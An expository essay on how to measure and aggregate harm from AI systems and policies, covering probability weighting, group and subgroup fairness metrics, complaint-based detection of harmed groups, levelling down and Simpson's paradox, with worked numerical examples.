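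Beckers and colleagues reply that C stands for two different things. People drive every day and treat the risk as practically zero, but they exaggerate the risk of a gas leak because it is new and frightening. To account for this, Beckers and colleagues use probability weighting, which replaces the real probability of an outcome with the weight people seem to give it. They conclude that there is no cycle, because C has a low weighted harm in the driving story and a high one in the gas story.

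This plausibly explains how people come to hold the three judgements, but it doesn't show that the judgements are correct. Five people can still be expected to die in either story. The trip for medication may also be reasonable even if the person making it judges the risk correctly. If an analyst values a life at \$10 million, a one-in-a-million risk of death is worth \$10 to avoid, and many people would pay more than that to get rid of a headache.

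Another example from Beckers and colleagues shows how a harm metric can hide deaths if it weights small risks as people do. Suppose a trip at the speed limit has a one-in-a-million chance of killing the driver, and driving at 80% of the limit halves that chance. People still prefer to drive at the limit, and a manufacturer of driverless cars has to choose a speed. Expected harm is lower at the slower speed, even counting the lost time. To match people's preference, Beckers and colleagues give the risk of death a weight of zero, which makes the faster speed count as less harmful. Over a billion trips, the faster speed would kill 500 more people. A zero weight for small probabilities is another per-person threshold and hides the same kind of harm.

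Exaggerating small risks can also cause harm. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and Beckers and colleagues cite the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's finding that deaths rose significantly as a result.

They also suggest treating the person who dies in A as a group of one, and adding a penalty because that group suffers disproportionately. With a large enough penalty, A counts as more harmful than B when B contains five million headaches. But for any fixed penalty, some larger number of headaches would still outweigh the death, so this approach can't preserve the judgement that no number of headaches could outweigh it.

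A better way to resist Norcross is to judge C by its outcome. Five people will probably die, and their deaths are worse than any number of headaches, so C is worse than B and the cycle disappears. But B then counts as less harmful than C even though each of the five million would rather take the risk than have the headache. That seems hard to accept, since people make this kind of choice whenever they drive to a pharmacy for headache pills.

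### Where the total fails

Totals and averages can't distinguish R, which costs ten people \$10,000 each, from P, which costs ten thousand people \$10 each.

A defender of totals can reply that dollars are the wrong unit. Losing \$10,000 is usually more than a thousand times as bad as losing \$10, because people give up luxuries first and necessities last. Suppose everyone has \$30,000 a year and welfare rises with the logarithm of income, a common assumption in economics. The total loss of welfare is then

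$$10 \times \ln\frac{30{,}000}{20{,}000} \approx 4.05$$

under R, and

$$10{,}000 \times \ln\frac{30{,}000}{29{,}990} \approx 3.33$$

under P, so R is about a fifth worse. If everyone has only \$12,000, R is more than twice as bad.

This reply deals with much of the everyday objection to totals, but it doesn't help if the units already measure welfare, since the total then treats R and P as equally bad by definition. The reply also requires the analyst to compare different people's welfare. Beckers and colleagues point out that a sum treats one person's harm of 1 as identical to another's, and not everyone accepts that such comparisons make sense.

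Another familiar objection is that adding up welfare would justify killing one person to save several others. Beckers and colleagues discuss Billy, a healthy man whose organs could save five dying patients. They argue that if harm is measured against each person's current state of health, taking Billy's organs harms him while leaving him alone harms nobody, so the unweighted sum of harms is lower if he is left alone.

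Their own formula gives that result only if the patients' default is to die. Suppose being healthy has a utility of 1, being alive but very ill 0.3, and being dead 0. If the patients' default is to stay alive but ill, each of the five loses 0.3 when the surgeon leaves Billy alone, because a transplant would have saved them. Their combined harm of 1.5 exceeds the 1 that Billy would lose, so adding up harms doesn't protect Billy under this baseline.

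### One unit of harm among a hundred people

People care about how a fixed amount of harm is distributed, but they don't simply want it spread as widely as possible. In *On Modeling Human Perceptions of Allocation Policies with Uncertain Outcomes*, Heidari, Barocas and colleagues (2021) ask how a policymaker might allocate one unit of harm among 100 equally deserving people. The policymaker could single out Bob, toss a coin between Bob and Chloe, give Bob, Chloe and David each a one-in-three risk, or hold a lottery among all 100. The expected total harm is one unit in every case.

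Singling out one person to be harmed seems unfair, but a lottery makes everyone worry. The US military draft raised the same concern. The size of the army determined how many men had to serve, but under an earlier system, men didn't know from age 18 to 26 whether they would be drafted. The government later gave 20-year-olds top priority, which concentrated the risk on one age group each year.

Heidari and colleagues model such preferences with a weighting function from the economist Drazen Prelec:

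$$w(p) = e^{-\beta(-\ln p)^{\alpha}},$$

where $p$ is the real probability and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. People overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, and $\alpha$ controls how strongly. When $\beta$ is 1, the perceived and real probabilities are equal at $1/e$, or about 37%. Perceived harm is the sum of everyone's weighted probabilities. With $\alpha$ at 0.65 and $\beta$ at 1, the options score as follows:

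| Who bears the risk | Real risk each | Perceived risk each | Perceived harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob alone | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Bob and Chloe | 50% | 45% | 0.91 |
| Bob, Chloe and David | 33% | 35% | 1.04 |
| All 100 people | 1% | 6.7% | 6.7 |

Heidari and colleagues prove that when $\beta$ is 1, perceived harm is lowest when two people each face a 50% chance of harm, whatever the value of $\alpha$ and however many people are available. They compare this to a machine that some US states once used for lethal injections. Two people each threw a switch, and a computer chose at random which of two sets of syringes to use, then erased the record. Each executioner therefore had a 50% chance of having killed the prisoner.

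The model fits less well when the risk is very small. Heidari and colleagues describe a company whose toxic waste either kills three people who live next to it, endangers a community, or gives each of three million people a one-in-a-million risk of a deadly disease. They suggest that the middle option might seem least bad, although three people die on average in every case. With the values used in the table, the three certain deaths score 3 and the three million small risks score about 12,000. The middle option scores below 3 only if the community has four to eight people, because in a larger one each person's risk is below 37%, and risks that low seem greater than they are.

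Few people would think the third option thousands of times worse than the first. Beckers and colleagues would also need a quite different weighting function for their drivers, who treat a similar risk as zero. A harm metric based on probability weighting would therefore score the same expected deaths very differently depending on how familiar the danger was.

Heidari and colleagues describe their work as purely interpretive. They don't recommend a way of allocating risk or take a side on whether policymakers should accommodate people's misperceptions.

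### Reporting concentration beside the total

An analyst can keep the total and report a second number that shows how concentrated the harm is. In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) propose an index that they say captures this concentration for harm from AI. They use 816 expert annotations of incidents from a public repository, each recording a type of harm and a group that suffered it. They rank nine groups by how serious harm to each one is, from artists and content creators (1) to the general public (9), and calculate a score for each type of harm. Political and economic harm scores 0.85, physical harm 0.73, and financial and business harm 0.51.

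The index is based on the Gini coefficient, the standard measure of income inequality, but it doesn't measure inequality. With $M$ groups, it reduces to

$$\text{AIH} = \frac{\text{average rank} - 0.5}{M}.$$

If every incident of some type harmed workers, who rank fifth of the nine groups, the score would be 4.5/9 = 0.5. If the incidents were divided equally among all nine groups, the average rank would also be 5 and the score would be the same. The index therefore can't distinguish harm concentrated entirely in one group from harm spread evenly across all of them.

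Vei and colleagues note that their index is a linear function of an existing measure of average severity, and that their ranking of groups is only an illustration. Swapping a few neighbouring groups in the ranking hardly changes which types of harm come out worst, but the score for political and economic harm ranges from 0.13 to 0.86 between the most and least favourable rankings. Because the general public ranks highest, harm to everyone counts as the most "concentrated". The index also counts annotations rather than people, so an incident that harms a million people can count the same as one that harms ten.

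The ordinary Gini coefficient does measure concentration, if an analyst applies it to each person's harm. It is 0 when everyone loses the same amount and approaches 1 when one person bears everything. Another option is to divide the square of the total by the sum of squares, as economists do to find the effective number of firms in a market. For harm, this gives the effective number of people who bear it:

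| Policy | Total harm | Gini coefficient | Effective number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 units from everyone | 1,000 | 0 | 100,000 |
| P | 1,000 | 0.9 | 10,000 |
| Q | 1,000 | 0.99 | 1,000 |
| R | 1,000 | 0.9999 | 10 |

The effective number is easier to interpret because it equals the number of people affected whenever they all lose the same amount. It can mislead when people lose different amounts. If a policy took everything that P takes, plus 100 units from one person outside G, the effective number would be about 120, although the policy would harm 10,001 people and ruin only one of them.

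Neither number depends on who the victims are, so both would stay the same if everyone who loses under Q belonged to G.

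## The case for comparing harm between groups

Beckers and colleagues consider a policy Q that takes 1 unit from each of 1,000 people. They argue that we would judge it quite differently if its victims were all poor African Americans than if they were chosen at random. Anyone who agrees needs a harm metric that records who the victims are.

The example fixes the harm at 1 unit per victim, which already allows for the fact that losing \$100 hurts a poor person more than a rich one, so poverty can't explain the whole difference. A better reason to care about the pattern is that it shows how the policy works. If chance picked Q's victims, about 100 of them would belong to group G, and almost always between 70 and 130. If all 1,000 belong to G, something about the policy must be selecting them, and similar policies may well select them again. Fifty policies like Q would cost each person \$50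 on average if their victims were random, but they would cost each member of G \$500 on average if all their victims belonged to G.

Someone who measures harm person by person can accept this without believing that groups themselves suffer. A victim in G has lost no more than any other victim, but she can also complain that the policy exposed her to ten times the average risk because she belongs to G. The group need not have faced discrimination. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a new freeway that harms the residents of a racially integrated, middle-class neighbourhood.

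### Which rates should be equal

Most research on comparing groups concerns classifiers, which make yes-or-no decisions about people. The simplest requirement is statistical parity, which holds when the same share of each group gets a yes. Another is equal false positive rates, which requires that among people who should get a no, the same share of each group gets a yes.

Suppose a benefits agency uses software to flag claims for fraud. In each of two groups of 1,000 claimants, the software catches 80% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 10% of the honest ones:

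| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 200 | 100 |
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 160 | 80 |
| Honest claims flagged | 80 of 800 | 90 of 900 |
| Share of all claims flagged | 24% | 17% |
| Share of flagged claims that are fraudulent | 67% | 47% |

The false positive rates are equal, but statistical parity fails. If the harm is a needless investigation, the second group even bears slightly more of it per head (90 cases against 80), because more of its members are honest. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) summarises a well-known proof that such conflicts are unavoidable when groups differ in how common the predicted trait is. No classifier can then combine statistical parity, equal error rates of both kinds, and scores that mean the same thing in every group. So an auditor has to decide which rate measures the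 harm. False positive rates seem the natural choice here, unless the agency's fraud records are biased, in which case nobody knows which claimants are honest.

Individual fairness starts from pairs of people instead. It requires the classifier to treat similar people similarly:

$$d_Y(f(x), f(x')) \le L \cdot d_X(x, x').$$

Here $d_X$ measures how different two people are in relevant ways, $d_Y$ measures how differently the classifier treats them, and $L$ sets how much difference in treatment is allowed per unit of relevant difference. Whether a policy passes depends on how $d_X$ is defined. If membership of G is irrelevant, policy P fails, because it takes 0.1 units from members and nothing from otherwise identical outsiders. But if an analyst decides that members differ from outsiders by 0.1 in some relevant way, and $L$ is 1, then P passes. The inequality sets a limit for each pair of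 people, so it can miss thinly spread harm, as a per-person threshold can.

Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement of (Un)fairness for Generative AI*, combine the two approaches. They separate morally arbitrary factors, which should not affect how much harm people suffer, from morally decisive ones, which can justify a difference. People with the same decisive factors should then face the same distribution of harm, even if their arbitrary factors differ. This is stricter than requiring equal averages. If everyone in one group loses 0.1, while in another group one person in every thousand loses 100 and the rest lose nothing, both groups have the same average loss despite their different distributions.

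Whether a system counts as fair depends largely on how factors are classified. Truong and colleagues list literacy among factors that might be decisive. If an auditor treated it as decisive, a chatbot that gave worse advice to people with little schooling could count as fair. Truong and colleagues say that their framework doesn't settle such choices, and that its purpose is to make people state them.

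### A penalty for disproportionate harm

Beckers and colleagues turn their example into a formula, which they call a collective utility model. An analyst lists in advance the groups that a policy should not harm disproportionately. The score is the total harm, plus a fixed penalty $\alpha$ if the average harm in any listed group exceeds the population average by more than $\beta$:

$$\sum_i h_i + \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if some listed group's gap exceeds } \beta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

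Suppose $\beta$ is 0.05 and $\alpha$ is 500. The table shows several ways 1,000 units of harm could be spread across the population. The analyst has listed G and, for the fourth row, the group of 50,000.

| Who bears the harm | Loss per victim | Largest gap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 members of G (policy P) | 0.1 | 0.09 | 1,500 |
| 1,000 members of G (one version of Q) | 1 | 0.09 | 1,500 |
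| 1,000 people chosen at random (Q) | 1 | 0 | 1,000 |
| A group of 50,000 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1,000 |
| Everyone | 0.01 | 0 | 1,000 |

The model distinguishes between the two versions of Q, as Beckers and colleagues intended, and also penalises P. But it misses the same total harm when that harm is divided among 50,000 people or the whole population.

If each member of a group loses $h$, nobody else loses anything, and the group makes up a share $s$ of the population, then the gap is $h(1 - s)$. The gap is smaller for larger groups because they pull the population average closer to their own. If women are half the population, a policy could take almost 0.1 units from every woman, nearly as much as P takes from each member of G, without triggering the penalty. The total harm would be almost 5,000 units.

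Beckers and colleagues suggest that the list could also include every small set of people, such as all sets of up to five, since it seems unfair for a handful of people to suffer for everyone else. But this would defeat the model's original purpose of distinguishing an unlucky thousand people from a targeted thousand. When chance picks Q's victims, any five of them still lose 1 unit each and have a gap of 0.99, so both versions of Q now trigger the penalty. Raising $\beta$ doesn't help, because neither version triggers the penalty once $\beta$ reaches 0.99. The analyst therefore has to leave the small sets off the list to tell the two versions apart.

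Another weakness is that the penalty is the same whether a gap is slightly above $\beta$ or a hundred times as large, and whether the policy overburdens one group or five. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that if every available policy triggers the penalty, the comparison depends only on the plain total. A penalty that grew with the gap would avoid this, though the analyst would still have to decide how much extra harm to accept to keep the burden even.

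### Subgroups that nobody listed

A list of groups can also miss harm to their combinations. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine a population with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and a classifier that accepts only Black men and white women:

| Acceptance rate | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
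| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| All | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A classifier can reject every Black woman and every white man, and accept everyone else, yet show no gap when an auditor compares Black people with white people or men with women. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering. In their experiments, standard learning methods produced similar violations on real data without anyone intending them.

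Checking every possible set of people isn't the answer, because any imperfect classifier is unfair to the set of people it gets wrong. Kearns and colleagues instead check all the groups that some simple rule can define from protected attributes such as race, sex and age. For each group they require

$$\text{share of population} \times |\text{group's rate} - \text{overall rate}| \le \gamma,$$

where $\gamma$ is a limit that the auditor chooses. For Black women in the example, the product is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. The version for false positives uses the same formula, with the group's share of people for whom "yes" would be a mistake.

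The condition multiplies the difference in rates by the group's share of the population, because nobody can estimate a rate reliably from a handful of people. This weighting can hide even total exclusion of a small group. Two rates can't differ by more than 1, so the product can't exceed the group's share of the population. If the limit $\gamma$ is 0.01, a classifier can wrongly reject every member of a group that makes up 1% of the population and still meet the condition. In a population of 100,000, that would be 1,000 people.

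When losses can be of any size, the same product behaves differently. In this table, 1,000 units of harm fall evenly on groups of different sizes:

| Group that bears the harm | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 people | 99.99 | 0.0100 |
| 1,000 people | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 10,000 people | 0.09 | 0.0090 |
| 50,000 people | 0.01 | 0.0050 |
| Everyone | 0 | 0 |

The gap shrinks almost ten-thousandfold between the first row and the fourth, while the product only halves. The product times the population is the harm that a group bears beyond its equal share, which is 900 units for P, so the product is a kind of total. A limit of 0.004 on the product would flag the harm to 50,000 people that Beckers and colleagues' penalty missed, but the product, like any total, is nearly the same in the first row and the third.

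### Why subgroup audits are hard

With 20 yes-or-no attributes, there are more than a million combinations to check. The main obstacle is finding the unfair group among so many, rather than collecting enough data. Kearns and colleagues point out that the sample an auditor needs grows only in proportion to the number of attributes, while the number of groups doubles with each new attribute.

They prove that this search is equivalent to a standard machine learning problem, predicting the classifier's decisions from protected attributes alone. If the decisions are unrelated to those attributes, no prediction beats guessing. In the gerrymandering example, an auditor who predicts that the classifier will accept Black men and reject everyone else is right 75% of the time, against 50% for a coin toss. In general, suppose a classifier accepts half of all applicants. If a group's share times its disparity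 is $\gamma$, the auditor can predict decisions correctly with probability at least $\tfrac12 + \gamma$. Conversely, any prediction that beats a coin toss by $\gamma$ reveals a group for which that product is at least $\gamma/2$.

Under the usual assumptions of complexity theory, learning theorists have good reason to believe that no fast audit can find the unfair group in every dataset, even when the group is defined as simply as "Black and female and over 60". Ordinary methods often succeed anyway. Kearns and colleagues used linear regression to search for unfair groups in a dataset on communities and crime with 18 protected attributes, and trained classifiers whose false positive rates were roughly equal across the groups. An auditor who finds an unfair group has proved that it exists, but an auditor who finds none may have missed one.

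Kearns and colleagues also describe multicalibration, a related requirement that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed independently for systems that predict probabilities. When predictions are calibrated, about 10% of the people given a 10% risk turn out to have the condition. Multicalibration requires this within every group in a large collection as well as overall. A system that is only calibrated overall could give everyone a 10% risk when the true figure is 5% in one half of the population and 15% in the other.

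Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a similar example for AI systems meant to reflect people's opinions. In one group 80% of people prefer option A, and in another group of the same size 20% do. A model that reverses the two figures gets the overall figure of 50% right but is wrong by 60 percentage points in each group. They also warn that finer groups contain fewer respondents, so an estimate for people of one age, gender and religion may rest on very few answers.

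Their example is hypothetical, but *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case of an average hiding weaker results for small groups. The researchers trained a small language model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then measured how much more probable the model made the preferred answers. On two datasets, scores tended to be lower than average for annotators with less common education levels. Those groups made few of the comparisons, so their scores barely affected the average. The researchers tested only 425 examples per dataset, so the scores for the smallest groups must rest on very few comparisons, though the same tendency in both datasets makes chance less likely.

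They also propose a remedy that needs no group labels: a training method that lets the strength of people's preferences vary, instead of assuming that every choice is equally firm. On a dataset with more than 1,500 annotators of varied backgrounds, one version of the method raised a model's win rate against a baseline from 51% to 62%, and the groups' own scores improved too. On a more uniform dataset, the same version lowered the win rate from 69% to 58%. A second version raised the win rate on both datasets, to 60% on the first and 72% on the second.

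### Inequality inside the groups

Closing the gap between groups can make individuals' losses more unequal. One of the indices that Speicher and colleagues split into between-group and within-group parts also works for harm. An analyst divides the average squared loss by the square of the average loss, subtracts 1 and halves the result. For the three policies, with G and everyone else as the two groups, it gives:

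| Policy | Between groups | Within groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Q, all victims in G | 4.5 | 45 | 49.5 |
| Q, random victims | 0 | 49.5 | 49.5 |
| R | 0 | 4,999.5 | 4,999.5 |

A regulator who cared only about the gap between groups could replace P with either R or the random version of Q, since both would close the gap. But the random version of Q would raise total inequality elevenfold, because it would take \$100 from each of 1,000 people chosen by lottery instead of \$10 from each member of G. Speicher and colleagues found the same trade-off in classifiers, where minimising only the inequality between groups can increase inequality within them enough to raise overall inequality.

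The change from P to Q is an improvement if the problem with P is that G bears everyone's burden, because the lottery solves that. But if the problem is that some people lose more than others, the lottery makes it worse.

### Finding harmed groups from complaints

Auditors often have complaints but no records of everyone a system affects. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* observes that many reporting systems never deliberately pool their complaints, and that these systems seem to have had little impact beyond the individual reports. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) shows how pooling can reveal a harmed subgroup. Its method flags a group when the group's share of the complaints is more than a set multiple of its share of the system's users. The method updates this comparison after every complaint and requires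 stronger evidence when there are more groups to check.

The ratio has two parts:

$$\frac{\text{share of complaints}}{\text{share of users}} = \text{relative risk} \times \text{relative reporting rate}.$$

Relative risk is how often the group suffers harm compared with the average. The relative reporting rate is how many complaints the group makes per harmful event, also compared with the average. If a group's ratio is at least 1.75 and no group complains more than 1.25 times as readily as average, its relative risk must be at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4. But if a group suffers harm twice as often as average and complains half as readily, its ratio is 1, so the method can't detect the extra harm.

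Dai and colleagues first tested the method on real reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. They ran three versions of it on the reports in order of arrival, checking 29 groups defined by age and sex. With the factor set at 2, the three versions flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34, 61 and 69 reports, between late February and late March 2021. They flagged boys aged 12 to 17 in May, the month regulators authorised vaccination for 12- to 15-year-olds. The result is impressive, though the researchers knew in advance which side effect to look for.

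Their second test used 2019 mortgage data from three of the largest US lenders. They counted being refused a loan despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio as the harm, and compared 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. Because no complaints existed, Dai and colleagues simulated them under different assumptions about who would complain. With a factor of 1.2, the version they recommend needed about 400 to 640 complaints on average to flag its first group, whose true risk was about 1.7 times the average. With a factor of 1.8, it needed roughly 4,600 to 16,400 complaints.

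Flags could also mislead. In one simulation where people in the worst financial shape complained most, a faster but less rigorous version of the method flagged the groups that complained most rather than those the lenders had treated worst. The flagged groups' true risk was on average only 5% above normal.

The method can detect thinly spread harm because it counts complaints and ignores how much each person lost. If one in every 900 members of G complains about P, that makes about eleven complaints, all from a group that makes up a tenth of the population. With 29 groups and a factor of 2, the recommended version would then flag G, although no single loss exceeds \$10. Harm to small groups is harder to detect. For the simplest version with a full statistical guarantee, a group one tenth the size needs roughly a hundred times as many complaints to stand out by the same ratio.

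People rarely complain about losing \$10, and often they don't know they have lost it. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), a harm enters a public database only if someone notices it, recognises it as a failure of AI, records it and reports it, and the database then picks up the report and accepts it as within scope. Sudden, dramatic harm to vocal and well-resourced people is the most likely to get through these stages, and slow, diffuse harm to marginalised people is the least likely. The framework's example is a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. Nobody can afford to sue, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

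*Why AI Harms Can't Be Fixed One Identity at a Time* (Bogucka, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) is the largest recent study of combined identities. It used a language model to analyse 5,300 reports of 1,200 incidents in the AI Incident Database and identified 1,513 harmed subjects. Age and political identity appeared about as often as race and gender, which suggests that audits limited to race and gender miss a good deal of harm. Some combinations of identities amplified harm up to threefold, including those of adolescent girls, lower-class people of colour and upper-class political elites. Because the study relies on incident reports, reporting bias matters when interpreting these results.

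The third of these combinations is a reason for caution. Journalists write about politicians, so a fake video of a senator is far more likely to enter a database than one of a shop assistant. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), which analyses the same database, warns that its figures do not represent AI harm in general. The amplification that Bogucka and colleagues found may therefore combine a higher risk of harm with a higher chance of being reported, as in Dai and colleagues' formula. For lower-class people of colour, under-reporting could mean the true figure is even higher.

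Even a reliable gap between subgroups does not show how the harm arises. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses Black women 20 percentage points more often than white men. Being Black and being a woman might each add 10 points, or the lender might treat only Black women worse. The gap is the same in both cases, but only in the second is the harm specific to Black women. In experiments on synthetic data, *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness* finds that current metrics respond more strongly to the first kind of bias and often miss the second entirely. To tell them apart, an auditor has to check whether the increase in the wrongful refusal rate for Black women, relative to white men, exceeds the sum of the increases for Black men and white women.

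### Closing a gap by harming the better-off

A group gap also shrinks when people outside the group lose more. Extending P's loss of 0.1 units to everyone would close the gap but add 9,000 units of harm. In Beckers and colleagues' model, any penalty above 9,000 makes this the better policy, even though it helps nobody. Philosophers call this levelling down, and many regard it as a decisive objection to valuing equality for its own sake.

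Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that fairness software routinely levels down, meaning that it equalises groups by making the better-off ones worse off. They imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 patients in each group will develop cancer, and that the system identifies 800 of the white patients and 600 of the Black patients. Its designers can reclassify borderline Black patients as high risk, which raises the number identified from 600 to 700 but causes more false alarms. If they judge any further false alarms unacceptable, they can equalise the detection rates only by missing another 100 cancers among white patients.

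No one deliberately chooses to lower the better-off group's rate. Equality alone doesn't determine what the common rate should be, since a system that misses every cancer in both groups is perfectly equal. Developers therefore pick the most accurate system among those that are equal enough. Changing the least certain predictions loses the least accuracy, and both groups have some of these. So the software raises the worse-off group's rate a little and lowers the better-off group's rate a little, which loses less accuracy than raising one group's rate all the way.

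Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and saw this pattern in both. They also cite an analysis of computer vision by Zietlow and colleagues, in which most fairness methods improved equality by finding fewer true cases in every group. Developers usually report only the difference between groups, so a reader can't tell whether the worse-off group gained or the better-off group lost. Publishing each group's rate would solve that problem with almost no extra work.

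The objection applies only when one group's loss doesn't help the other. If a hospital has a fixed number of scans, giving more to Black patients means giving fewer to white patients, which redistributes harm without levelling down. The toolkit results alone don't show that the better-off group's loss was avoidable, since one group's rate rose as the other's fell. Preventing that loss would have reduced accuracy more, which in screening might mean many more false alarms. Mittelstadt and colleagues would usually accept more false alarms in medicine, where a missed cancer is far worse than an unnecessary scan.

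They would keep group comparisons because they see a gap as a useful warning that a system may be harming people in different ways. But they object when developers use the gap to choose which system to deploy. For that choice they propose minimum rate constraints, which require the system to reach a set standard for every group. With a minimum of 700 cancers found per 1,000, the designers in the example could stop after the first step and leave the white patients' rate at 800.

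For a harm metric, the equivalent is a cap on the average harm in each group. Harming people outside a group never helps a policy meet the cap, so the cap gives no reason to level down. A cap of 0.05 rules out both P and taking 0.1 from everyone. But a cap permits any inequality below it, and R meets it easily because it still depends on averages.

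## Which grouping to believe when the totals and the groups disagree

Harm can rise in every group while the overall average falls. Suppose two groups, A and B, each use an AI system 50,000 times a month, and the system causes harm in 1% of A's uses and 10% of B's. Its developer then releases an update, and the mix of users changes at the same time:

| | Uses before | Harmful before | Uses after | Harmful after |
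|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50,000 | 500 (1%) | 90,000 | 1,080 (1.2%) |
| B | 50,000 | 5,000 (10%) | 10,000 | 1,200 (12%) |
| Everyone | 100,000 | 5,500 (5.5%) | 100,000 | 2,280 (2.28%) |

The overall rate has more than halved, but each group's rate is a fifth higher than before.

This is an example of Simpson's paradox, named after the statistician Edward Simpson, who wrote a paper on it in 1951. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021) defines it as an association that emerges, disappears or reverses when a population is divided into subpopulations. In a reversal, a comparison that holds in every group goes the other way in the whole population. Early in the pandemic, for instance, a larger share of people with confirmed Covid-19 died in Italy than in China, but within every age group the share was larger in China.

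### Why the mix of groups matters

An overall rate is a weighted average of group rates. If group $g$ accounts for a share $w_g$ of uses and has a harm rate of $r_g$, the overall rate is $R = \sum w_g r_g$. Writing $w'_g$, $r'_g$ and $R'$ for the values after the update, the change is

$$R' - R = \sum_g w'_g\,(r'_g - r_g) + \sum_g (w'_g - w_g)\,r_g.$$

The first sum comes from changes in the groups' rates and the second from changes in the mix. In the example, the first is +0.38 percentage points and the second is −3.6, so the overall rate falls by 3.22 points. If the mix had stayed the same, the second sum would have been zero, and the overall rate would have risen from 5.5% to 6.6%. A reversal therefore requires the weights to differ between the two things being compared. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (Gong and Meng, 2017) traces the paradox to two aggregation rules that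 people adopt without noticing.

The remedy is to compare like with like within each group, then average the differences using one set of weights. Medical researchers do something similar when they combine several trials. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that pooling all the patients as if they were in a single study can reverse the apparent effect of a treatment.

A reversal isn't always possible, because an overall rate always lies between the lowest and highest group rates. If the update had raised A's rate to 11%, above B's old rate of 10%, no change in the mix could have hidden the damage. Simulations suggest that no more than about 3% of random tables contain a reversal. But analysts can divide real data in many ways, and a company that wants a flattering result can keep trying until it finds one. Its readers may not notice, since only 12% of university students in one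 survey knew that a pattern found in every group may not hold overall.

Someone who prefers to add up everyone's harm can point out that counts don't reverse like this. If the number of harmful uses rises in every group, the total must rise too. Here the number fell in B, from 5,000 to 1,200, because B used the system much less.

### Graduate admissions at Berkeley

The best-known case concerns applications to graduate school at the University of California, Berkeley, in autumn 1973. DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions* gives the campus totals: Berkeley accepted 44% of 8,442 male applicants but only 35% of 4,321 female applicants. The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* has the figures for the six largest departments:

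| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|
| A | 62% of 825 | 82% of 108 |
| B | 63% of 560 | 68% of 25 |
| C | 37% of 325 | 34% of 593 |
| D | 33% of 417 | 35% of 375 |
| E | 28% of 191 | 24% of 393 |
| F | 6% of 373 | 7% of 341 |
| All six | 45% of 2,691 | 30% of 1,835 |

About half of the men but only 7% of the women applied to departments A and B, which accepted most applicants. A second University of Pennsylvania page weights each department by its total number of applicants, using the same weights for both sexes. The average admission rate is then 39% for men and 43% for women.

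The reversal is only partial, because men did better in departments C and E. The women's lead in the reweighted figures also depends entirely on department A, without which the rate is about 33% for both sexes. The gap against women therefore disappears in the data from the six departments, but those data are weak evidence of a gap in women's favour.

Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and William O'Connell published the original analysis in *Science* in 1975. They found few departments on the campus with a statistically significant difference between men's and women's admission rates, and about as many of these favoured women as men. After allowing for which departments people applied to, they found a small bias in women's favour. They concluded that the admissions committees were fair on the whole, but not that women had escaped discrimination. They thought upbringing and earlier education had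 steered women towards crowded and poorly funded fields. Their comparison also assumed that men and women applying to the same department were equally well qualified, which admission rates can't confirm.

Buyl and De Bie (2022), in *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness*, use the case to show that aggregation can influence the conclusion, not that some forms of aggregation are better than others. That is true, but an auditor still has to choose a table, and the causes behind the data often give a reason to prefer one.

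### When the finer table is wrong

It is tempting to think that the more detailed table must be right. The computer scientist Judea Pearl shows why this is a mistake. Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson’s Paradox*, gives these recovery rates for 80 patients:

| | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 60% of 30 | 70% of 10 |
| Women | 20% of 10 | 30% of 30 |
| Everyone | 50% of 40 | 40% of 40 |

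Gender is a common cause here because it influences both who takes the drug and who recovers. Men recover more often with or without treatment and are also more likely to take the drug, which makes the drug look good in the bottom row. The separate rows correctly show that the drug makes recovery less likely. If men and women had taken it in equal numbers, 40% of patients would have recovered with the drug and 50% without it.

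Now suppose the numbers are the same, but the first two rows are patients with low and high blood pressure, measured after treatment. Of the 40 treated patients, 30 now have low blood pressure, compared with 10 of the 40 untreated patients. If the drug caused that difference and lower blood pressure helps people recover, comparing patients with the same blood pressure leaves out the drug's main benefit and counts only its side effects. Because treatment affects blood pressure, the bottom row is the one to believe, provided that treated and untreated patients were otherwise alike.

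The same 80 records support opposite decisions, so a doctor can't choose between the tables using statistics alone. Pearl's back-door criterion relies on knowledge of causes. It permits grouping by a variable if the decision doesn't affect that variable and the grouping blocks every path between decision and outcome that starts with a cause of the decision. Pearl also proves that an action that makes an outcome more likely in every group must make it more likely overall, as long as the action doesn't change the groups' relative sizes.

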